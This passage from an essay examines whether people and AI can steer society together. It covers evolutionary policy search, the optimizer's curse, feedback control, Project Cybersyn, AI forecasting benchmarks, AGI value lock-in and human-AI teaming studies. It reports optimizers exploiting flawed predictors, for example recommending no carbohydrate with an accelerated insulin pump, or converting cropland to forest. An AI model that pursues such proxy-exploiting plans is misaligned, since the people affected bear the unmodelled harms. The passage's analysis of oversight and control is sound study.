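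The team also ranked workplace and school closures as the most important measures, which agrees with the 2020 finding. This agreement is weak evidence about the disease, because the team got its ranking by studying how a predictor from the 2020 study responded to thousands of combinations of measures. The organisers had given every team that same predictor for this phase.

Young, Francon and colleagues say in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023) that results from the competition informed decisions in Valencia and Iceland's decisions about reopening schools in autumn 2021. They do not say what either government would have done otherwise, or report any measured effect on infections or costs. The Icelandic case comes closest to a government acting on a prescription, but it cannot show that the prescription worked.

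The system's later record was mixed even as a forecaster. AI for Good lists the Delta surge in India among its successes, but the system missed the Omicron surge of December 2021, which "happened everywhere at once". The model had relied on the virus reaching some countries before others, so that it could use data from the first to predict what would happen in the rest. The loop stopped at the start of 2023 because Oxford ended its daily updates for most places, and the system's public demonstration, evolution.ml's *AI-based Intervention Recommendations*, stopped updating too.

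### Combining experts' policies, and planning land use

Two later projects improved the search. In *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024), Meyerson, Francon and colleagues trained a neural network to copy each of the 169 Prescriptors that teams had submitted to the competition. They used these copies as the first generation of an evolutionary search. After 100 generations, the search had found policies that beat about three-quarters of the best submitted ones on both cases and strictness, and it did better than a search that started from random networks. Some teams whose own policies had scored poorly still supplied useful parts.

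These comparisons all used the same predictor that had guided the search. They show that the machine could combine experts' ideas into policies that scored higher on the predictor, but they could not detect a policy that scored well only because the predictor was wrong. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor's errors can build up over time when someone applies its policies in the world, and that nobody had yet tried the system with real decision-makers.

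Young and colleagues looked for changes in land use that would release less carbon or absorb more. The context is a square of the map, a quarter of a degree on each side, with its present mix of forest, crops, pasture and towns. The action is a new mix, though the system may not change towns or forest that people have never disturbed. The outcomes are the carbon released and the share of land changed. The Predictor was trained on carbon figures from a simulation of land-use changes since 1850, so it is a model of that simulation.

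The search found a strategy that its designers had not expected, which was to make a few very large changes where they would do the most good. They compared one evolved policy with a simple rule that converts the most carbon-rich opportunities first, up to a fixed limit in each square. Both changed just under 20 per cent of the land on average, but the land absorbed 18 tonnes of carbon per hectare under the evolved policy and 14 under the rule. The evolved policy beat the rule on both measures in only one of 24,204 test cases, and did better overall because of these few large changes. A planner who judged each square separately could easily have missed this strategy.

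The same policy got much of its result by turning cropland into forest, because the program's goals didn't account for people's need for food. The researchers then added a third goal, to change as little cropland as possible, and the search found policies that beat the simple rule on all three goals. The original omission was obvious to anyone who looked at the recommendation, but a harmful side effect that the data doesn't record would be harder to notice.

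The method has done better where people could easily test its suggestions. Francon and colleagues report that earlier systems with the same elements produced more effective web pages and better growing recipes for basil than human designers had. These examples support the idea that people working with machines can bring about a chosen outcome in small, repeatable tasks. The COVID-19 and land-use projects show that a machine can search a huge number of national policies, which planning requires, but not yet that it can find one that works.

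### Previewing the consequences

With evolutionary prescription, a person sees the predicted results of complete policies and can adjust the policies before choosing one. People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, usually approve or correct one proposed action at a time, often without knowing what will follow. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes an alternative called simulation-in-the-loop collaboration, in which the agent shows the person several possible futures before the person commits to one.

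In one example, an agent planning a trip proposes a cheap connection with a one-hour wait between flights. A user who sees only this proposal will probably accept it. Under the proposed scheme, the agent also shows that the short wait carries a 30 per cent risk of delay, that a later flight would avoid the risk for another $50, and that the user could fly to a different airport. The user may then discover a preference they hadn't thought to mention, such as being willing to pay more to avoid worrying about a delay.

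The designers of such a system must decide how far ahead to look, how many futures to show and in how much detail. A longer preview reveals more consequences but is less reliable, and a person comparing a dozen futures may understand none of them. He and Lim also warn that language models asked to imagine the results of their own actions may invent facts, leave out important dependencies or be too optimistic. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence that previews improve decisions.

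If the agent that proposes a short connection also estimates the risk of delay, the same mistake can produce both the proposal and the reassuring estimate. The person then has more information but no independent check. An engineer can at least test a separately trained Predictor on data it has not seen.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

People who use even an unbiased Predictor to choose among many plans will tend to overestimate the plan they pick. Suppose a ministry compares 1,000 policies that would all do equally well. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates lie within 1 unit of the truth. The ministry picks the policy with the highest estimate. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average, so the chosen policy looks about 3.2 units better than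 it is, although it is no better than the others.

Decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse as more policies are compared. The best of 10 such policies looks about 1.5 units too good, and the best of a million about 4.9.

Searching is still useful despite the curse when some policies really are better than others. Suppose the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 1,000 policies will then appear to be about 4.6 units above the average but will really be about 2.3 units above it. The ministry will be disappointed, but it will still have done much better than by choosing at random. However, relying on the estimate could lead it to make a change that does more harm than good. If replacing an average policy with the new one would itself lose 3 units of value, the estimated gain of 4.6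 would seem to justify the change, but the true gain of 2.3 would not.

This calculation does not exactly fit an evolutionary search. The candidates are related, so the Predictor's estimates for them share many errors, and 1,000 of them offer fewer separate chances of a lucky estimate than 1,000 unrelated ones. But the search also breeds new candidates from those that score well. If the Predictor overrates one policy, the search will produce more policies like it and may increase the same error.

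The search for a plan can lead to actions unlike any in the data, where the Predictor's forecasts have the least evidence behind them. *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* (Khanna, Francon and Miikkulainen, 2024) used 729 hourly records from a single patient to search for ways to keep blood sugar steady while avoiding insulin injections. The evolved Prescriptor recommended eating no carbohydrate and running the insulin pump much faster than the patient ever had. This worked in the model because the Predictor forecast only one hour ahead, too soon for blood sugar to fall far. A patient who kept following the advice could become dangerously ill.

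In one version of the experiment, the researchers let the search consider up to 300 grams of carbohydrate in an hour, although the patient's records stopped at 112. The system's chat program then gave a user 292 grams as the best amount, which also contradicts the advice to eat none. The Predictor in this study was a random forest, which averages the results of similar past cases and so cannot learn how the effects of 292 grams would differ from those of the largest amounts on record. Young and colleagues found the same weakness in their land-use project, where a random forest made the most accurate forecasts on worldwide test data but badly underestimated the effects of large changes. They chose a slightly less accurate neural network to guide the search, because a Predictor used for planning has to estimate the effects of actions that nobody has taken yet.

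### How far the remedies go

One remedy is to distrust high estimates in advance, as Smith and Winkler recommended. In the example where true values and errors vary equally, the ministry should halve each policy's apparent advantage over the average, which turns 4.6 into the correct 2.3. It should reduce less certain estimates more, so a modest but well-tested policy may then rank above one that initially had a much higher estimate. The correction works only if the ministry knows roughly how large the errors are.

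Miikkulainen and colleagues tried to estimate the uncertainty in their COVID-19 forecasts by training a second model on the Predictor's past errors and using it to put a range around each forecast of the growth rate. In a test, the ranges that should have contained 95 per cent of the results contained 93 per cent. But they had kept only the 17 countries where the Predictor was most accurate, out of the 30 most affected, and the test days came from the same period as the training days. The ranges became very wide for the policies that lifted most restrictions, which was a useful warning. However, an uncertainty estimate based on past errors can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the forecast. When the researchers suggested that Britain might have avoided a full lockdown by closing its schools on 16 March 2020, they left out the uncertainty estimates for that forecast because the estimates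 were so unreliable.

A small trial protects better against overestimating the chosen policy. If a ministry tests its ten best-looking policies in a few towns, the luck that put them at the top will not carry over to the new results. The best of those results will still tend to overstate its policy's value, though by less, and a further trial of that policy can expose the error.

Repeating the whole loop also exposes the Predictor's mistakes. A policy whose results the Predictor overestimates will score well in the search, so someone will try it, and its poor result will go into the data for the next Predictor. Francon and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial problem with one number for the context and one for the action. Their method came close to the best solution after 125 trials, while two standard methods that learned without a Predictor were still far from it after 1,000. They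 also found that a Prescriptor trained with a series of different Predictors is less likely to exploit the errors of any one of them.

The COVID-19 project lacked this third step. A trial on an artificial problem requires almost no resources and gives its result at once. In an epidemic, an infection takes about two weeks to appear in the figures, and a failed trial makes people ill. When a government turns land into forest, the land may take decades to absorb the carbon that the model predicted, and the planners who chose the policy will probably have retired by then.

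## Steering when the future cannot be foreseen far ahead

Planners who must wait decades for a result have only a forecast to guide them in the meantime, and several thinkers have argued that nobody can make such forecasts for a whole society. But steering does not always depend on forecasts. An autopilot, for example, can hold a course through gusts that nobody forecast. So even if these thinkers are right, it would take a separate argument to show that nobody can steer a society, however capable the machines.

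### Reasons to doubt long-range foresight

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a short argument that nobody can predict the course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, since anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as to scientists, because no predictor can obtain its future results before working them out.

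Popper's argument leaves room for some forecasts. A forecaster can say that a discovery is likely without knowing its content, as engineers did when they projected the falling price of solar panels. Popper accepted forecasts of what would happen under stated conditions. He was attacking the belief that history obeys laws from which a thinker such as Marx could predict where it will end.

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), that the facts needed to run an economy never exist in one place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A central office that asked for all such facts would get them late and incomplete. Prices convey some of this information instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users buy less without knowing why it is scarce.

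Capable machines weaken Hayek's objection to central planning, since they can read far more reports than any ministry. But they can't read what nobody has written down, and people who expect a planner to act on their answers may not answer honestly. Hayek's argument is also stronger against running an economy from the centre than against giving it a direction. A government that taxes carbon, for example, sets an aim and lets each firm find its own cheapest way to cut emissions.

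Small errors in a forecast can grow. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a computer weather simulation and typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. After about two simulated months, the two runs had nothing in common. Real weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead for the same reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Better instruments help only a little. If an error doubles every day, halving it at the start extends the forecast by one day. Nobody has measured such a rate for society as a whole, and it surely differs from one quantity to another. Demographers, for example, can say roughly how many people will be over 70 in twenty years, because those people are already alive.

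In *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, which introduces his entry for a 2014 essay contest, the economist Robin Hanson compares humanity to a person clinging to a log in the rapids of a wide, murky river at night. That person should look for rocks and for the few places within reach, since wondering which river would be nicest would be useless. Hanson writes that people coordinate worse over larger distances and longer times, and that their organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. He thinks today's world is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

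The rise of farming is the usual example of a large change that nobody chose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers they competed with. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one made the decision. But this case is better evidence about coordination than about foresight, because a band of hunters who foresaw the whole outcome would have been no more able to prevent it.

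Hanson's wider claim is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history without the people who tried to change it. But people have deliberately brought about at least one large change, the eradication of smallpox. The disease had killed people for thousands of years when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against it in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The campaign's staff could not forecast where smallpox would appear next. They searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, and they did this faster than the virus spread.

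### How feedback replaces foresight, and when it fails

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies autopilots and thermostats, explains why this can work. Take a process that follows the equation

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t),

where x(t) is the distance from the desired course at step t and u(t) is the correction. With no correction the distance doubles at every step, so an error of 0.01 grows to about 10 in ten steps.

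Suppose a controller measures the distance at every step with an instrument that may be wrong by up to 0.01. The reading is x(t) + e, where e is the error, and the controller applies a correction of −2 times the reading. The next distance is then 2x(t) − 2(x(t) + e) = −2e, which is never more than 0.02, however long the process runs. A controller that could correct only once, at the start, would need an instrument about 500 times as accurate to stay within 0.02 at the tenth step, and about 500,000 times as accurate at the twentieth.

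If the readings arrive five steps late, the controller has to estimate where the process is now by multiplying the old reading by 32 (five doublings) and adding the effect of the corrections it has made since. The error in the reading also grows 32-fold, from 0.01 to 0.32. It doubles once more before the new correction takes effect, so the distance can reach 0.64. The table compares this process with a slower one, in which the distance grows by 10 per cent a step.

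| Correction | Distance doubles each step | Distance grows 10% each step |
|---|---|---|
| None, after ten steps | 10.24 | 0.026 |
| Every step, readings up to date | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Every step, readings five steps late | 0.64 | 0.018 |
| Every step, readings ten steps late | 20.48 | 0.029 |

The faster a process changes, the less delay people can tolerate when trying to control it. Central banks can work with monthly figures and with interest rates that take a year or more to affect prices, because inflation usually changes slowly. But if epidemic figures are two weeks old and cases double every three days, the true epidemic is about 25 times as large as the figures show. People who review a machine's work more slowly than the machine produces it face the same problem.

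Popper drew a similar lesson for politics. He favoured "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government makes a limited reform, compares the result with what it expected, and corrects its mistakes. He still supported steering society even though he argued against prophecy, but he distrusted plans to remake a whole society at once, because so many things change together that nobody can tell which of them caused the result.

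Feedback cannot always replace foresight. It requires repeated readings and a chance to act on them, and a government cannot fight a nuclear war and then adjust its policy. It also requires an early sign of the outcome that matters. A pension fund's managers can measure its balance every day, but they learn only decades later whether they promised too much, so they have to rely on a forecast.

### Enough responses, and some kind of model

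Even a controller with perfect and prompt readings will fail if it has too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, called this the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on the general theory of control. Variety here means the number of different states that something can be in.

Suppose 64 kinds of disturbance can strike a system, its regulator has 8 responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then turn only one disturbance into a given outcome, so the 8 responses can bring at most 8 disturbances to the same outcome. The 64 disturbances will therefore lead to at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 different outcomes. The regulator would need 64 responses to hold the system to a single outcome.

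The law is strict only where its second condition holds, and often it does not. A watertight hatch keeps the cargo dry in rain, hail and spray, so one response handles all three disturbances. Where disturbances need different responses, a government can make more responses available by letting towns and firms handle their own problems, which is close to what Hayek recommended. Capable machines might add more, since they can draft a separate plan for every town. Otherwise the government has to prevent some disturbances from arising or accept a less exact aim.

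In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They proved that the simplest regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible always gives the same response to the same state of the system. They used "model" to mean only this fixed match between states and responses.

The good regulator theorem does not prove that anything that controls the world well must contain a model of it, although admirers often cite its title as proof. John Wentworth explained why in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The regulator in the theorem sees the complete state of the system, so it doesn't need to represent anything hidden. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always makes that response counts as a model of the system. The theorem also judges a regulator by how predictable the outcome is, but a predictable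 outcome can be bad, as when a ship sinks on every voyage. Wentworth proved a stronger version for a regulator that must store information before it learns which of many tasks it will face. That regulator must keep everything in its input that is relevant to the state of the system.

The example with late readings fits this better than the original theorem does. A controller with fresh readings only had to multiply each one by −2. The controller with late readings also needed the rule that distances double and a record of its own corrections, so that it could calculate the present distance from an old reading. If it had treated each old reading as current, the distance would have kept nearly doubling at every step, almost as it would with no steering. The longer the delay, the more a controller depends on a model, and therefore on forecasting.

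### Project Cybersyn

Chile tried to run part of its economy on these principles. Salvador Allende's socialist government took office in November 1970 and soon owned or managed hundreds of firms, but it had few people who knew how to run them. Official statistics could arrive months late. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency, invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who had built on Ashby's work, to design a better system.

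Beer's plan had four parts. A network of telex machines, which send typed messages by wire, linked factories with Santiago. A computer program called Cyberstride compared each factory's figures, such as its stock of raw materials or the number of absent workers, with what it predicted from that factory's past figures. If a figure strayed too far from the prediction, the factory's managers would hear first and have a set time to fix the problem before the alert went to the level above. This was Beer's answer to the problem of variety, because it kept most disturbances away from a ministry that could not have dealt with them all. The third part, CHECO, would simulate the whole economy so that officials could try out policies. The fourth was an operations room with seven swivel chairs and screens on the walls, where officials would discuss the results.

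The network had its main test in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government and shopkeepers and professional groups joined them. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and used the telex machines to find out which goods were short, which roads were open and where the remaining trucks were. Eden Medina reports in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the standard history, that the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. A former official later said that it had helped the government use some 200 trucks to supply the capital while about 40,000 drivers were on strike.

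Nobody can say how much worse the shortages would have been without the network. It did not end the strike, which stopped in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The telex was the oldest technology in the project. It let people in many places report within hours what they saw, and people in Santiago made the decisions.

The more ambitious parts never did what Beer designed them for. Officials never used CHECO to set policy. The operations room was a working prototype, but its screens showed slides that graphic designers had drawn by hand, and no one governed from it. Cyberstride reached only some of the nationalised firms. On 8 September 1973, according to Medina, Allende ordered the operations room moved into the palace. The armed forces overthrew him three days later and abandoned the project.

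Medina treats the system as a serious attempt to build political values, including some freedom for individual factories, into a technology. She also shows that its engineers mostly consulted managers, although the government had promised that workers would take part. Critics at the time feared the system would become a tool of central control, and a later government could have made it one by removing the delay that gave factories the first chance to act.

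Cybersyn's main lesson about feedback is that the choice of what to measure matters. The system monitored production, but other problems brought Allende down. Consumer prices more than doubled in 1972, foreign credit became scarce, and the country split politically. Even perfect data on every factory's coal supply would not have helped the government respond to any of these. Still, two years under such conditions are too little to show that a calmer country with better computers would also fail.

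### How well machines forecast world events

When measurements arrive late, steering depends on forecasts, and machines have become much better at making them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of comparisons between human and machine forecasters, reports October 2025 results from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were more accurate than the language model GPT-4.5, with an average squared error of 0.081 compared with 0.101.

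By July 2026 several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters, as the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had an accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate grows less reliable with time.

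On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a public forecasting site, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or a European country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his winning program, Hindustan Times reported. In July, forecasters on the site had put the chance of a machine winning that contest at 15 per cent, according to Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

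One win in a contest of this kind proves little about who is better. Alexander noted that only two of the spring contest's top ten were still in the top ten midway through the summer contest, which suggests that luck matters a good deal. The entrants are also not necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

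Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the machines, which cannot see the forecasters' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest figures. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. A team of the ten best machines scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though that does not prove the teams equal. People still took the top four individual places. The machines vary widely in quality, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

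No one yet knows whether machines will become better forecasters than people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists whom Alexander quotes, expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. The near-equality between machines and people in 2026 fits their view, but it would also occur if machines were overtaking people and going on to become much better forecasters.

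These results concern short horizons. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large gain, but the horizon is still less than a year.

There is hardly any record of machmake forecasts over longer periods by which to judge them. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Their estimates were 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10. This agreement is only partly reassuring, since forecasters who read the same material can share the same mistake, and nobody can check the answer for fourteen years. There is a little evidence about human forecasters. Philip Tetlock and colleagues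 (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made up to 25 years earlier. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.

Popper's difficulty also appears in the forecasting record. Alexander's later essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they still gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the famous unsolved Millennium Problems in mathematics within the year, and Alexander counts this forecast among their failures. Some researchers think the forecasters have had a long run of bad luck. Others suspect that forecasting from how often things happened in the past works badly in a field that keeps producing new things.

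Machines seem weaker at conditional forecasts, which steering depends on, than at ordinary ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there told Alexander that the machines had probably improved since then but were still behind the best people. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. A bad economy may lead voters to throw out the government and then continue under the next one, so a forecaster could rightly predict "if the opposition wins, the economy will be weak" even though the opposition would not cause the weakness. To separate cause from correlation, the institute is testing machines on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

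For a government that steers by feedback, the speed of machine forecasts may matter more than how far ahead they look. A panel of superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, whereas the company FutureSearch, according to Hindustan Times, delivers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, so an official could request a new one every morning. Faster forecasts shorten only part of the delay, because laws still take time to pass and infections still take time to appear in the figures.

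### Choices that might last

People who choose a long-term aim for civilisation will not be there to make the corrections needed to reach it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work, could make those corrections instead. They think it would be technically possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

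The argument relies on copying software and checking the copies. Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Software doesn't have to age, and its owners can store many copies far apart, compare them regularly and restore any that have changed. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks, independently of the others. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of losing the record at each check falls to about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001 per cent. The institution would also need enough power, or a firm enough agreement with its rivals, that no outsider could overthrow it.

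Such an institution would again use feedback, this time on the aim itself. It would need only to notice and reverse each departure from its values, not to foresee a million years of events. Assadi accepts the technical point and adds that the result would count as humanity choosing its future if some group of people had decided what goals to give the machines. It is a separate question whether anyone could state values that would still make sense in circumstances nobody has imagined. Majority votes among identical copies would not reveal a flaw in the original.

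So far the only evidence is weaker and comes from institutions run by people. Religions and some political constitutions have kept, for centuries, features that gave them no obvious competitive advantage. John Adams wrote in 1787 that American institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and that if they began wrongly they would return to the right path only by accident. Two years later Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

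The philosopher William MacAskill agrees with Jefferson where the stakes are highest. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he advises people to delay decisions that could force civilisation onto one path, and to write an end date into those they cannot delay. He would apply this to the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space, where he thinks we do not yet know enough to decide well. His model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force after another four. The promise of a second negotiation helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

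End dates also have drawbacks. The United States banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. A rival who wants a lasting guarantee will also value a commitment less if it will expire. Delay does not always preserve choice either. In the doubling process, a controller that waits five steps faces a correction 32 times as large, and a country that puts off agreeing on rules for space may find that another has already taken the resources. MacAskill admits that many of his suggestions may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

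All this advice assumes that people can recognise a lasting decision when they make it, and their record is poor. Hitler's supporters spoke of a Reich that would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic to divide the lands they might discover. Six years later a Portuguese fleet landed in Brazil, on Portugal's side of the line, which is partly why more than 200 million Brazilians speak Portuguese today. MacAskill's example, whose result is still unknown, is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though the others were an afterthought, although they hold far more resources. So an end date protects later generations only from decisions that somebody thought important enough to limit.

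## What people contribute when they work in the loop

Without people, a plan can still succeed and feedback can keep it on course, so the premise that people contribute needs separate evidence. People might improve the result by adding knowledge or judgement that the machine lacks. They might also choose what the machine pursues, and stop or change its work when it goes wrong. Researchers have measured improvements to the result in hundreds of experiments. Evidence about stopping the machine is scarcer, but a company that sells AI agents published some in 2026.

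### How much a person adds to the result

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), which is called augmentation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35), which is the opposite of synergy.

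The g in these figures is Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It includes a correction because small experiments tend to exaggerate this ratio. Suppose people working alone score 60 on average in a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 means that people with AI average about 65, and if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beats about 70 per cent of those without it. If the better of the person and the AI averages 80 alone, with the same spread, a g of −0.35 means that the two together average 76.5. Researchers can use g to combine exam marks, diagnoses and minutes saved, but not to judge whether a gain in speed is worth as much to a hospital as an equal gain in accuracy.

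AI agents did almost all the work of the review, which reruns on a schedule as new studies appear. The agents began with 1,759 papers, followed citations in both directions until they had 15,495, selected 2,403 by their abstracts, and kept 420 after looking for the full text. They accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, published in English, that measured how well people performed both alone and with generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent built on another company's model recheck random samples. That agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check, and warn that models from different companies may still make similar errors.

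The finding about synergy is less secure than the one about augmentation, because it depends on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-machine pair, because it uses the better of two measured averages, which the optimizer's curse tends to inflate. An employer would also have to guess in advance whether the person or the machine was better.

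The augmentation figure has a different weakness. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers do not publish small studies with disappointing results. For both figures, more than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments, so the averages are of little use for predicting the effect in any particular job.

Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the machine divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. This is the most encouraging result for synergy, but it is only an association. The experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the chance that one would stand out by luck.

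### Why a better machine leaves less to add

The same three researchers had found a similar pattern with older systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, few of which involved generative AI. On average, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the two by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

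One of the experiments in that review shows both results. Its researchers used the same screen layout and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate for different tasks. People working alone could spot fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, and with the AI's advice they reached 69 per cent, which was still worse than the AI alone. People working alone could identify birds in photographs 81 per cent of the time, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

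In their 2026 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues report the effect of relative strength only for augmentation, and, as expected, people gained more from an AI that was better than they were. The paper does not show whether people who are stronger than a generative AI still do better with it than either does alone.

Simple arithmetic shows why a person's contribution tends to shrink as machines improve. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a person checks each answer. The person corrects 40 per cent of the machine's mistakes but also overrules 5 per cent of its right answers.

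| Machine's right answers | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 | 35 | 785 |
| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but helps only when the machine is right less than about 89 per cent of the time. In the last row, the person would have to overrule fewer than one in 120 of the machine's right answers to avoid doing harm.

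People can also waste good advice by ignoring it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors diagnosed difficult cases with or without GPT-4, then a leading language model. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors who used it scored 76 per cent and those who didn't scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Chess with a computer partner

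Chess went through this change earlier than most kinds of work. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer. Teams of people and computers were soon stronger than either alone. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were skilled at choosing which program to consult about each position and knowing when to doubt its answer.

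Once the programs became far stronger than any grandmaster, a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players are allowed to use programs and can take days over a move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. That leaves the players very little room to do better than someone who just copies the program's moves. It doesn't prove that they add nothing, because chess between perfect players is probably a draw anyway.

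### The aim as a human contribution

Critics of the idea that people and machines can steer the future together argue that competition will remove people from the work, and that people will then lose any say they had over the result. If a machine works better alone and costs less, a firm that keeps a person in the loop will lose business to one that does not.

One reply is that chess and the experiments leave out what people distinctively do, which is choose the aim. The rules of chess fix the aim, and so does an experimenter who asks for the name of a bird and scores everyone on accuracy. A person who decided that counting birds mattered more than naming them would score zero. Even the "AI alone" in these studies worked toward an aim that a researcher had set.

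Margondai and colleagues also distinguish two things that people call "judgement", setting preferences and checking output. Leaving the work to a machine does not obviously make it harder to decide what counts as success, but checking the work is a skill that may decline without practice.

The reply supports the contribution premise in its modest form, in which it is enough for people to choose the aim. But people often discover what they want by looking at what they are about to get. The land-use researchers, for example, set out to protect cropland only after they saw their policy turn it into forest. If they hadn't understood the recommendation, they would have kept the wrong aim. So someone who can no longer check a machine's work can still set an aim, but will find it much harder to revise one.

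A person's approval of an aim does not prove that the aim came from them. If a machine drafts the goals and a tired official signs them, the official may contribute no more than a ship's officer who approves each change of course without looking at the chart.

### The ironies of automation

Whether people can stop or change a machine's work is an older problem than AI. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how it affects the operators of automated equipment such as industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest tasks, has fewer chances to practise the skills they require, and spends the remaining time watching a machine that rarely fails, a task people do badly. When the machine does fail, the operator has to take over in an unfamiliar situation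 with rusty skills.

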